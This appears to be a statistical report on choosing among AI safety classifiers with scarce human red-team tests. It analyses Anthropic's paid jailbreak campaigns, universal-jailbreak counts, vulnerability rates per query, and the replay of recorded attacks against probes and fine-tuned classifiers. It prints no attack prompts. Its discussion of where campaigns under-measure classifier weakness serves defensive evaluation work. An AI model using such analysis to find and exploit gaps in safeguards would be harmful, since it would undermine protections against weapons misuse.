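# Choosing Among Many Safety Classifiers with Few Human Red-Team Tests

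## Choosing among safety classifiers when each test needs a person

A safety classifier is a model that reads the prompts people send to an AI system, the system's answers, or both, and blocks those it judges to be misuse. Developers add classifiers because people keep finding jailbreaks that get past safety training. A jailbreak is a prompt worded or disguised so that the system answers a request it would normally refuse. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against the model alone, and 4.4% succeeded against the same model with classifiers added.

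A developer may have dozens of classifiers to choose from, and the most trusted tests need people to attack the guarded system or judge whether its answers are harmful. These tests are slow and expensive, and if the developer spreads them evenly over all the candidates, there may be too few to tell the good ones apart. The developer can instead test in rounds and drop weak candidates between rounds, which is called sequential elimination. It is hard to drop candidates early without sometimes losing the best one because it did badly by chance. Statisticians have studied how to choose the best of several options since at least the 1950s.

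### Where the candidates come from

Classifiers differ in what they score and how developers build them. An input classifier scores only the prompt, an output classifier only the answer, and an exchange classifier the answer together with its prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models of two sizes as classifiers. They also trained linear probes, which compute a harm score from the guarded model's internal activations and so need almost no extra computation. They then combined a probe with a separate classifier, either by averaging their scores in various proportions or by running the classifier only on what the probe flags. Developers can also vary which layers the probe uses, how many tokens its score is smoothed over, and which loss function it is trained with.

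A few such choices quickly produce many configurations. In a small student project, *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) combined four on-off safety instructions with three filter modes, which gave 48 configurations. Ready-made products add more options. A comparison that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published with NVIDIA covers specialist safety models, moderation services and general language models with a classifier prompt. This report counts each complete configuration, with its threshold fixed, as one candidate, so the same classifier at two thresholds is two candidates.

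### Why human tests are scarce

In human red teaming, people test a guarded system by trying to get harmful answers out of it. Automated attacks are cheaper and good for quick iteration. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely on synthetic benchmarks alone can overfit to a limited set of test cases, and say that regular human attacks must complement these benchmarks.

A red-teaming campaign takes a lot of labour. In Anthropic's first, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months testing a single prototype. Sixteen campaigns of that size would take 48,000 hours or more. Skilled testers are also scarce. Anthropic reports that 13,960 people tried the public demo that followed, of whom 339 got past at least one of its eight questions and four got past all eight.

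Somebody then has to judge the answers. Many teams use another language model for this, as Anthropic did in its campaigns, but most practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) still considered human judgement more trustworthy. Human judgement is expensive, because a grader who reads an answer about nerve agents has to know enough chemistry to tell whether the method would work. From here on, the unit of cost is a grading, which is one person's judgement of one candidate's result on one attack prompt.

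### Miss rate and false refusal rate

The miss rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of attack prompts on which the guarded system gives a harmful answer. It describes the classifier and the guarded model together, because an attack can fail in several ways: the classifier blocks it, the model refuses by itself, or the disguise spoils the answer. The last effect can be large: Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% when they put the questions through one of the jailbreaks. The classifier's log of blocked prompts is therefore not enough to work out a miss rate, and someone has to check the answers to the prompts that got through.

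The developer also needs to decide what counts as harmful before testing begins. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight evaluators on identical model outputs. The choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the attack success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. If a developer grades some candidates by one standard and the rest by another, the ranking may reflect differences between the standards rather than between the classifiers.

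The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks. Most classifiers produce a score and block whatever scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false refusals, and at a low enough threshold the classifier blocks everything and has a miss rate of zero. A candidate with a 5% miss rate is therefore not clearly better than one with an 8% miss rate if it also refuses ten times as many harmless requests.

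Developers usually fix a false refusal rate, adjust every candidate's threshold to meet it, and then compare miss rates. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) set four jailbreak defences to block 1% of an external set of text. Its fifth defence, a guard model, gives only a categorical verdict, so it has no threshold to adjust. To compare such a candidate fairly, a developer has to measure its false refusal rate and adjust the other candidates' thresholds to match it.

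This step needs plenty of harmless traffic but no attackers. A candidate with a true false refusal rate of 0.1% will block about 10 of 10,000 harmless requests, give or take 3, so a few hundred requests would be too few to set the threshold. The match holds only for the kind of traffic in the sample. Cunningham and colleagues' probe refused as much of WildChat as their other classifiers did, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

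### Three costs, and which of them elimination saves

People first have to write attack prompts. A developer can send each prompt to every candidate, so this work need not grow with the number of candidates. Grading does grow, since each candidate's result on each prompt may need its own reader. People also have to run a new attack campaign against each candidate, in which they see what it blocks and adapt. Reusing old attacks is a poor substitute for this. Anthropic tested some inexpensive classifiers on prompts that outside red-teamers had written against other classifiers, and cautioned that best practice calls for adaptive red-teaming before anyone takes the results at face value.

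Suppose 16 candidates face the same 200 attack prompts, and each survivor then gets its own campaign. Without elimination, the developer needs 200 prompts, 3,200 gradings and 16 campaigns. If eight candidates drop out after the first 50 prompts, the developer needs only 2,000 gradings (800 in the first round and 1,200 in the rest) and eight campaigns, but still needs all 200 prompts.

Dropping a candidate saves a little computing but almost no human grading when one label per prompt can be used to score every candidate. For example, when input filters are tested on fixed text, a person marks each prompt once as misuse or harmless, and a computer can then score any number of filters against those marks. The Artificial Analysis comparison worked this way, using three open datasets. Recorded conversations can too, if a person labels the recorded answer once and each classifier gives a yes or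 no.

When a person must label each test item, the goal is to label as few items as possible. An item on which all the candidate classifiers agree cannot change their ranking, so labels should go to items on which they disagree. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for picking informative items. In a test on more than 1,500 pretrained classifiers, it needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best one. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) uses the pattern of agreement among the classifiers to choose which item to label next. Neither method drops classifiers, because doing so would not reduce the number of labels needed.

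Each candidate classifier needs its own gradings when the candidates change what the attacker receives. An output classifier may cut an answer off halfway, and the part already sent may be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues used recorded attacks and counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, which they concede may understate attack success. A person could determine whether each attack succeeded by reading every truncated answer, but this would require one grading per candidate per prompt. The same number of gradings is needed whenever the guarded system writes a new answer for each candidate.

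### Three different goals

A developer may want the single best candidate. *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2016) states the fixed-budget form of this problem, which is to minimize the chance of naming the wrong option with a given total number of tests. (The "arms" are those of slot machines, and testing a candidate once is a pull.) In the fixed-confidence form, the developer sets the permitted chance of a wrong choice in advance and tests until the results meet it. Both differ from the better-known bandit problem, in which every pull earns money and the player tries to win as much as possible while learning. That player avoids the second-best machine, but a developer has to test the second-best candidate many times because it is the one most easily mistaken for the best.

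Another developer may only want to keep a set of good candidates. If there is money for three new campaigns, the developer needs three strong candidates, and their exact order is unimportant. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026), which studies human evaluation of translation systems, advises evaluators to decide first whether they care about all models equally or mainly about the top ones. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that testing every model equally often is optimal when every rank matters equally. When only the top ranks matter, equal testing wastes effort on clearly inferior models.

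To certify a candidate, the developer must show that its miss rate is below some limit, say 10%. Knowing that it beats the others does little to show this, because even the best of sixteen candidates can be above the limit. A candidate can also be well below the limit without being the best, but showing that it is below takes many gradings of that candidate.

### Errors from many comparisons

Chance affects the results for all three goals. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two candidates were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For example, a candidate that misses 10 of 200 attack prompts has an observed miss rate of 5% and a 95% interval from about 2.7% to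 9.0%.

Chance can make a stricter filter look worse than a looser one, as it probably did in Abdulkadir's results. One filter mode blocked answers with a harm score of 0.5 or more, and another blocked only those with 0.8 or more. On the same answers, the second mode can never block more than the first. Yet with no safety instructions added, 44% of the malware prompts succeeded under the first mode and 38% under the second, a difference of three prompts out of 50. The most likely explanation is that the system wrote new answers for each run.

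False findings become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. Sixteen candidates make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. If all sixteen were equally good and someone tested every pair at the 5% level, six pairs on average would appear to differ. If one of the sixteen is already deployed and the developer compares the others only with it, there are 15 comparisons. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false finding among all the tests. For 15 independent tests of equally good candidates, it would be $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 54%. The actual rate is somewhat lower because these tests all share the deployed classifier's results, but it is still far above 5%.

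A more lenient measure is the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared findings that are false. A developer who declares ten candidates better than the deployed one, and holds this rate at 10%, should expect about one of the ten to be a mistake. That may be tolerable for a shortlist, where a mistake wastes one campaign, but it is harder to accept when the developer is choosing which classifier will protect a public system. Corrections exist for both error rates, and testing in rounds makes them more necessary, since each look at the results is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for a finding.

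### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a developer has 16 candidate classifiers, all set to the same false refusal rate, and can pay for 3,200 gradings. The guarded system writes a new answer for each candidate, so each grading counts for only one candidate. The table lists each candidate's true miss rate, which the developer doesn't know, and the average result expected from 200 gradings of that candidate.

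| Number of candidates | True miss rate | Expected misses in 200 gradings | Gap to the best candidate, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10 | – |
| 3 | 8% | 16 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 12% | 24 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 40 | 4.7 |

The standard error is the typical distance between an observed figure and the true one through luck alone. For a miss rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Equal allocation gives each candidate 200 gradings, and if each candidate gets its own separate prompts, the standard error of the difference between the best candidate and one at 8% is

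$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{200}} \approx 0.025.$$

The true gap of 3 percentage points is only about 1.2 times that. If the developer picks the candidate with the fewest misses and breaks ties at random, the choice will be wrong roughly one time in four. The wrong pick will nearly always be one of the three candidates at 8%, which limits the damage, but an attacker would still get through more than 1.5 times as often as against the best candidate.

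Adding gradings would help only slowly. An 80% chance of detecting the 3-point gap in a single comparison at the 5% level requires about 1,060 gradings for each of the two candidates. Grading all sixteen that many times would take around 17,000 gradings, more than five times the budget. Half of the actual budget, 1,600 gradings, goes to the eight candidates at 20%, though 50 gradings each would on average have put them 2.3 standard errors behind the best one.

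### Published uses of elimination

The nearest published procedure for safety systems is in *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which searches for good harnesses. A harness is the layer of written policy and program code around an AI agent that uses tools. Each new harness must first load and run, then pass a small mixed test of benign and hostile tasks. A statistical gate then stops it if an upper confidence bound on its performance falls below that of the undefended agent by a set margin. Harnesses that pass go on to the full set of tasks, and results from earlier stages count towards the later ones. Because the gate compares each harness with the undefended agent, it removes only those that make the agent perform worse. Two useful harnesses would both go on to the full set of tasks, even if one were much better than the other.

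Other groups eliminate candidates more strictly on related problems. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pilots safety-training recipes on a small scale and runs full training only for a shortlist. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) drops a fixed number of candidate harnesses at each stage and gives the rest the same new batch of tasks, always running the current harness alongside them as a reference.

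Abdulkadir's project comes closest to classifiers themselves. An optimisation program ran 24 trials, each with 10 prompts from each of three datasets, and the best five configurations were then tested on 50 prompts from each. Abdulkadir estimates the saving over testing all 48 configurations in full at roughly a factor of ten, but counting the second round, it is nearer a factor of five (1,470 prompts against 7,200). The first round was a coarse filter, because a rate measured on 10 prompts can only change in steps of 10 percentage points. The same classifier also did both the filtering and the grading.

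Software graded the results in all four cases. We found no published use of sequential elimination to choose among safety classifiers based on human grades, so the evidence has to come from classifier comparisons without elimination and from elimination in other fields.

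## Four Anthropic classifier systems compared through paid attack campaigns

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham and colleagues compared four classifier systems by paying people to attack each one. The newest system had the fewest successful attacks per query and is by far the cheapest to run. The cost saving is easy to measure, but the robustness ranking is much less certain because it rests on 21 successful attacks in about 1.7 million queries, and the campaigns differed in more than the classifier.

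### How a campaign works

Anthropic ran its first paid attack campaign for *Constitutional Classifiers*. It invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to report security flaws. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and one report could earn up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One had seemed to, but Anthropic traced its success to a bug in the software around the classifiers. The prototype was far too strict to deploy because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

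The 2026 paper follows the same plan, with eight questions and a maximum payment of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Attackers query the guarded model as often as they like, then submit their best attack with an estimate of the hours it took.

People do the attacking, but software grades the answers. An unguarded model first answers each question, and a language model turns those answers into a rubric, which is a list of details that a useful answer would contain. Another model then counts how many of these details appear in the attacker's result. An answer passes if it scores at least half as much as the unguarded model's. (The rubric grader makes errors too, and these can differ between systems.)

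Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on at least six of the eight questions, and a universal jailbreak if it passes on all eight. The threshold covers several questions because an untrained person trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers at many separate steps, so an attack that works on only one question would be of little use.

### The four systems and their results

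The last-generation system has separate input and output classifiers, and the exchange system replaces both with a single exchange classifier. In the two-stage cascade, a small exchange classifier reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one, which makes the decision. The production system's first stage is a linear probe that passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the two stages' scores.

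The campaigns varied in size, so Cunningham and colleagues compare the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query. They publish no significance test for these rates. We calculated the intervals and p-values in the table from their counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities and queries | Rate per million queries (95% interval) | One-sided p against last generation | Compute cost, last generation = 100 | Refusals in production traffic |
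|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 (10–32) | – | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1–32) | 0.25 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (3–21) | 0.11 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28) | 0.15 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

All three newer systems have lower observed rates than the last generation, but the intervals overlap heavily. If the production system's true rate were the same as the last generation's, its campaign would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one would not be very surprising.

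### Testing whether two rare rates differ

An exact test shows how surprising such results are. Attackers found 15 high-risk vulnerabilities in the last-generation and exchange systems combined, and sent 226,000 of their 921,000 queries (24.5%) to the exchange system. If the two systems were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange campaign. The expected number there would be 3.7, compared with the 2 that attackers found.

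The number in the exchange campaign then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 15 tosses of a coin that lands heads 24.5% of the time. The chance of two or fewer is

$$P(X \le 2) = \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.245^{k}\, 0.755^{15-k} \approx 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 \approx 0.25.$$

Two equally robust systems would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. The test is called conditional because it takes the total of 15 as given, so there is no need to estimate the underlying rate. It is exact because it does not use the bell-curve approximation, which is poor for counts this small. The p-value is one-sided because it counts only results in favour of the newer system, which makes an advantage easier to show than it would be with a two-sided test.

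The same calculation gives a p-value of 0.11 for the two-stage cascade, with 18 vulnerabilities in total and a 45.0% share of the queries. It gives 0.15 for the production system, with 14 vulnerabilities and a 22.2% share. None of the three p-values is below the usual 5% threshold. The evidence for differences among the newer systems is weaker still. The production system has the lowest rate, but comparing it with the two-stage cascade gives a p-value of 0.51.

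Anthropic says in its summary that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts "by more than half". The observed rates support this, but the exact 95% interval for the ratio of the exchange classifier's rate to the last generation's runs from about 0.05 to about 2, so the count of two is also compatible with no improvement.

The smaller campaigns could hardly have produced a clear result. Even if attackers had found nothing in the exchange or production campaign, the p-values would have been 0.026 and 0.038. Both are below 0.05, but above the 0.017 that a developer would normally require for each of three comparisons to hold the family-wise error rate at 5%.

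Pooling the three newer systems, which all use exchange classifiers, gives a somewhat stronger result. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last-generation system, a difference with a one-sided p-value of about 0.045. This is modest evidence that the exchange design helps. It would be more convincing if someone had planned the grouping before the counts were known, because four systems can be grouped in several ways and one of them may look good by chance.

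All these calculations treat the vulnerabilities as independent events. An attacker who finds one weakness can often find a similar attack, so several reports may reflect a single discovery. If that happened in these campaigns, the intervals in the table are too narrow.

### How many queries a clear answer would take

Suppose the exchange classifier really does have the observed rate of 8.85 vulnerabilities per million queries, and the last generation 18.71. If both systems received the same number of queries, about 32% of all vulnerabilities would turn up in the exchange campaign, instead of the 50% expected from equally robust systems. For an 80% chance of detecting this at a one-sided 5% level, the total number of vulnerabilities must be about

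$$N \approx \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{0.321 \times 0.679}}{0.5 - 0.321}\right)^2 \approx 46.$$

Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard normal values for the 5% level and 80% power. The two systems together yield 27.6 vulnerabilities for every million queries sent to each, so finding 46 would take roughly 1.7 million queries per system, as many as all four campaigns used together. If the exchange classifier really halved the rate, campaigns of the actual sizes would have had only about a 15% chance of producing a significant result.

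Cunningham and colleagues estimate that attackers spent 1,736 hours on the production system's 198,000 queries, or about 114 queries an hour. At that pace, 1.7 million queries would take around 15,000 hours per system. Distinguishing the production system from the two-stage cascade would take even more queries, about 6 million per system, because their observed rates are closer together and both are lower.

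In the running example, about 1,060 gradings per candidate were enough to separate miss rates of 5% and 8%, because roughly one grading in 15 finds a miss. The precision of a comparison depends almost entirely on the number of misses or vulnerabilities found, and Anthropic's campaigns found only one high-risk vulnerability per 80,000 queries, so they need far more queries. A developer with 16 candidates would need about 27 million queries to give each one a campaign of the required size, so campaigns like these can't serve as the first round of an elimination.

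A developer could learn more from the same campaign by recording how many of the eight questions each attacker got answered, or how many hours each question took. Successes on single questions are far more common than successes on all eight. In Anthropic's first campaign, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question. But these counts measure something slightly different from the danger the classifiers are meant to stop, which is an attack that works on every question. A classifier that gives up single answers slightly more often may still be better at preventing such attacks.

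### What else differed between the campaigns

More queries would reduce random error but would not remove the differences between the campaigns. Cunningham and colleagues revised the rules between the second and third campaigns, and the guarded model also changed.

| System | Guarded model | Target questions | Maximum payment and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | original eight | original |
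| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | original eight | original |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | four of eight replaced | raised to $35,000, revised rules |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | four of eight replaced | raised to $35,000, revised rules |

The rules changed between the second and third systems, so the fairest comparisons are between the first two systems (p = 0.25) and between the last two (p = 0.51). The smallest p-values, 0.11 and 0.15, come from comparisons across the rule change.

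Cunningham and colleagues argue that the guarded model matters little, because the 2025 work found that the classifier largely determines how robust the whole system is. Anthropic's replay of prompts from its first campaign gives this some support. Safety training alone lowered the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. But that experiment used versions of one model, so it doesn't show whether a more capable model would give fuller answers to a disguised request, or whether a later model's training would make it refuse more of them.

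The new questions could have had a larger effect. In the 2025 campaign, attacks succeeded on the hardest of the ten questions in only four reports, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. An attack must succeed on six of eight questions to count as a high-risk vulnerability, so replacing four questions could by itself lower the count if the new ones were harder, or raise it if they were easier.

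Under the new payment rules, attackers earn more for universal jailbreaks, with a bonus for each especially detailed answer, and less for attacks that work on fewer questions. They therefore have more reason to keep improving a promising attack, but less reason to report one that works on only six questions. Cunningham and colleagues also gave them the old questions and rubrics to practise on and a clearer definition of a universal jailbreak. This help should have made the later systems easier to break.

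In the first campaigns attackers used up credits with each query, while in the later ones queries were free. Attackers may send more queries for each idea they try when queries are free, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per query without any change in robustness.

Cunningham and colleagues also filter the queries, counting only those from users whom the classifier blocked more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who used the access for other purposes. The filter is sensible, but its effect depends on the classifier under test. A stricter classifier blocks casual users more often, so more of them exceed the 5% threshold and have their queries counted. This makes its vulnerability rate look lower even though attackers put in no more effort.

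The net effect of these differences is hard to judge. Anthropic had already faced this problem in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which defends the safeguards on a model that might help people make such weapons. The company relied partly on campaigns against earlier classifiers, and warned that the deployed ones were smaller, had a lower target for false refusals, and might be less robust than those results implied. It added that other questions might be easier to jailbreak, and that attackers would adapt.

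A developer comparing two classifiers can avoid most differences between campaigns by running both at the same time, with the same guarded model, questions and payments, and assigning attackers to them at random. Having each attacker work on both systems in turn gives a closer comparison, but attackers may carry ideas from the first to the second, so half of them should start with each system. Cunningham and colleagues also compared some classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges. This removes differences between campaigns, but attackers have no chance to adapt to each classifier.

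### Universal jailbreaks and the skill of the attackers

On the last-generation system, four attacks got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. The attackers estimated that these took 27 hours each on average. One attack did the same on the exchange system after 100 hours, and none did on the production system.

Testers found no universal jailbreak in the production system, which is encouraging, but the campaign was short for such a rare event. If universal jailbreaks were equally likely per query on the production and last-generation systems, all four would still have been found in the larger last-generation campaign about 37% of the time.

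The time to the first vulnerability has a similar weakness. Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers took 30 hours to find the production system's only high-risk vulnerability, longer than they took to find the first one in any other system. But the first of 13 discoveries will usually come sooner than a lone discovery, even when the systems are equally hard to break. Cunningham and colleagues warn in an appendix that such measures depend much more on the amount of red-teaming than the rate per query does, so they use the rate as their main measure.

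The two-stage cascade shows how much the result can depend on who attacks. In the bounty campaign, no single attack got the system to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper does not give the number of queries or hours they spent, so the rate cannot include this work. Their success still means that a developer cannot treat a bounty campaign that finds no universal jailbreak as evidence that none exists.

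The paper also thanks three outside organisations for red-teaming various versions of the system, but does not specify which versions they tested or what they found. If the experts who broke the two-stage cascade had attacked the production system with the same effort, their results would be better evidence of the difference between the two than the counts of five and one.

### What the campaigns do support

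The savings in computing do not depend on rare events. The production system uses 3.5% as much computing as the last generation and about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, against 23.7% for the classifiers it described in 2025. Part of the saving came from newer base models and software improvements, which by themselves cut the second-stage classifier's computing by a factor of three. Most of the rest came from letting a first stage that needs little computing handle nearly all traffic.

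Refusal rates are also fairly easy to measure, because ordinary traffic is plentiful. Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. The comparison is with a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals from the 2025 work, which was about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and, as Anthropic said at the time, not statistically significant. The production system's rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% of the last-generation system in the 2026 paper, and slightly higher than the rates of the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade. Cunningham and colleagues measured the production system during a month of shadow deployment, in which it scored real traffic, and the others in their first week of use, so small differences may come from the traffic.

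All three newer systems refused less ordinary traffic than the previous generation, so the lower vulnerability rates don't come from blocking more of everything.

A developer choosing among these four systems mainly needs to know whether the low-compute production system gives up much protection. The campaigns give better evidence on this than on which system is most robust. The same exact method, with 95% confidence in each case, puts the production system's true rate at no more than about 1.5 times the last generation's, the two-stage cascade's at 1.2 times and the exchange classifier's at 1.8 times. These limits assume that differences between the campaigns did not favour the newer systems, which is uncertain. Even so, the production system is a reasonable choice without proof that it is stronger, because it uses a twenty-eighth of the compute and shows no sign of being weaker.

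A campaign too small to rank two systems can still be worth paying for, because each vulnerability it finds shows the developer a real weakness, and one example can be enough to start fixing it. Additional attacks on the last-generation system revealed the weaknesses that led Anthropic to try exchange classifiers.

### Reports on newer classifiers

Anthropic describes jailbreaks of its newer cybersecurity classifiers by severity. It proposes a draft scale from 0 to 4 in a post about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily it can be turned into a working attack, and how easily it can be discovered. HackerOne runs a programme for reporting these jailbreaks.

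In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 and says the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Neither that summary nor the post on severity gives query or vulnerability counts from a campaign, so they provide no rate to compare with the four above.

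A severity scale helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, since a count of jailbreaks gives the same weight to an attack that answers six questions as to one that answers eight. But finding no critical jailbreaks could mean that the classifier is strong or that it was tested only a little. To compare classifiers, a developer also needs to record how many people attacked each one, for how long, with how many queries and under what rules.

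## Replaying one set of recorded attacks against every candidate

A developer who records attacks once can run every candidate on the same recordings. Cunningham and colleagues did this with about 7,000 recorded exchanges on the same weapons topics as the campaigns. They tested a probe, two fine-tuned classifiers and several combinations, each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

The exchanges came only from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier. People who write many attacks tend to repeat their tricks, so a classifier trained on some of a person's prompts would detect the others more easily. Rubric grading worked as in the campaigns, with extra filters to remove refusals. Cunningham and colleagues also capped the exchanges at 20,000 tokens, which excludes longer attacks.

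### What the replay found

The larger of the two fine-tuned classifiers is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller one is about a third its size. The probe, built on Claude Sonnet 4, missed fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and almost matched the larger one.

The probe's miss rate was about 1.4% when it read every layer of the model, and higher when it read fewer. If that rate is out of all 7,000 exchanges, it amounts to about 98 misses, compared with 21 high-risk vulnerabilities across all four paid campaigns. The replay therefore gives far more events to compare, but they are less serious, because it counts every harmful answer, not only those from attacks that work on most of the questions.

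With so many events, Cunningham and colleagues could also compare variants of the probe's design, which would be too expensive to do with a separate paid campaign for each one. Smoothing the probe's score over about 16 tokens reduced the miss rate, and so did a loss function that gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. Combining the two reduced it the most.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked best. It missed far fewer attacks than either alone, while averaging the two fine-tuned classifiers helped only a little. This is probably because the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's scores were, so the probe more often caught attacks that the larger classifier missed. Cunningham and colleagues then used the probe to select which exchanges to pass to the larger classifier.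 This missed fewer attacks than using the larger classifier alone and took about a hundredth of the computing.

These figures slightly overstate how well the combinations perform, because Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair that gave the lowest miss rate on the same exchanges. The effect is probably small for the best pair, since equal weights did nearly as well.

### Reusing attacks made against other classifiers

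Anthropic had already used old attacks to compare classifiers that need little compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested classifiers that read only the prompt and look for requests about biological weapons. Their harmful test set had around 4,000 machine-generated prompts and another 2,500 that red-teamers had written against a different generation of Claude models during the first paid campaign.

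The candidates were probes, separate classifiers of several sizes, and copies of the guarded model with only the last layers retrained. A copy with a single retrained layer performed about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25% to the guarded model's compute. The two better probes performed between separate classifiers that add 2% and 9%. A simpler probe that averages over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, probably because averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text.

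Cunningham, Peng and colleagues averaged each candidate's detection rate over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, because they considered miss rates at a single threshold too noisy to compare. The average has less random error, but the candidate with the better average can still miss more attacks at the threshold the developer will use.

They also trained some candidates several times, with the data in a different order each time. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one gave no clear improvement beyond the variation between these runs. A developer choosing a training recipe has to allow for this variation, but one choosing among finished classifiers does not, because they will deploy the same classifier they tested.

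Cunningham, Peng and colleagues call for adaptive red-teaming. They also warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because a probe sits inside the model that the attacker is manipulating.

### Why shared prompts need fewer gradings

Sending the same prompts to every candidate also reduces random error. Some attack prompts are harder than others for every classifier, so if two candidates get different prompts, one may do worse only because its prompts were harder. If they get the same prompts, the shared difficulty cancels when the developer subtracts one miss rate from the other.

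Suppose candidate A has a miss rate of 5% and candidate B one of 8%, like the best candidate and its closest rivals in the running example. On shared prompts, the results might divide like this:

| | B stops the attack | B misses the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A stops the attack | 91% | 4% |
| A misses the attack | 1% | 4% |

The discordant prompts are the 4% that only B misses and the 1% that only A misses. Score each prompt +1 if only B misses it, −1 if only A misses it, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference in miss rates, $0.04 - 0.01 = 0.03$. The square of the score is 1 on a discordant prompt and 0 on any other, so its average is the discordant share, 0.05. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

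$$\text{Var}_{\text{paired}} = (0.04 + 0.01) - (0.04 - 0.01)^2 = 0.05 - 0.0009 \approx 0.049.$$

With separate prompts, the two variances add up to $0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.08 \times 0.92 \approx 0.121$.

The number of prompts needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so sharing prompts reduces the number needed by a factor of about 2.5. The size of the reduction depends on how often A and B miss the same attacks. In the table below, the miss rates stay at 5% and 8% and only the overlap changes. The last column gives the number of prompts per candidate needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the two-sided 5% level.

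| Missed by both | Missed only by A | Missed only by B | Variance per prompt | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 3% | 0.029 | 260 |
| 4% | 1% | 4% | 0.049 | 430 |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 0.079 | 700 |
| 0.4% | 4.6% | 7.6% | 0.121 | 1,060 |

In the last row A and B miss attacks independently of each other, and sharing prompts saves nothing.

In the running example, 200 shared prompts put the best candidate 1.9 standard errors ahead of a rival at 8%, compared with 1.2 for separate prompts. If each of the three rivals overlaps with the best candidate as in the second row, the chance of picking the wrong candidate falls from roughly 25% to at most about 7%. The developer pays for 3,200 gradings either way. Even with shared prompts, an 80% chance of a significant result would take 430 gradings for each of the 16 candidates, or about 6,900 in total, which is more than the budget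 allows.

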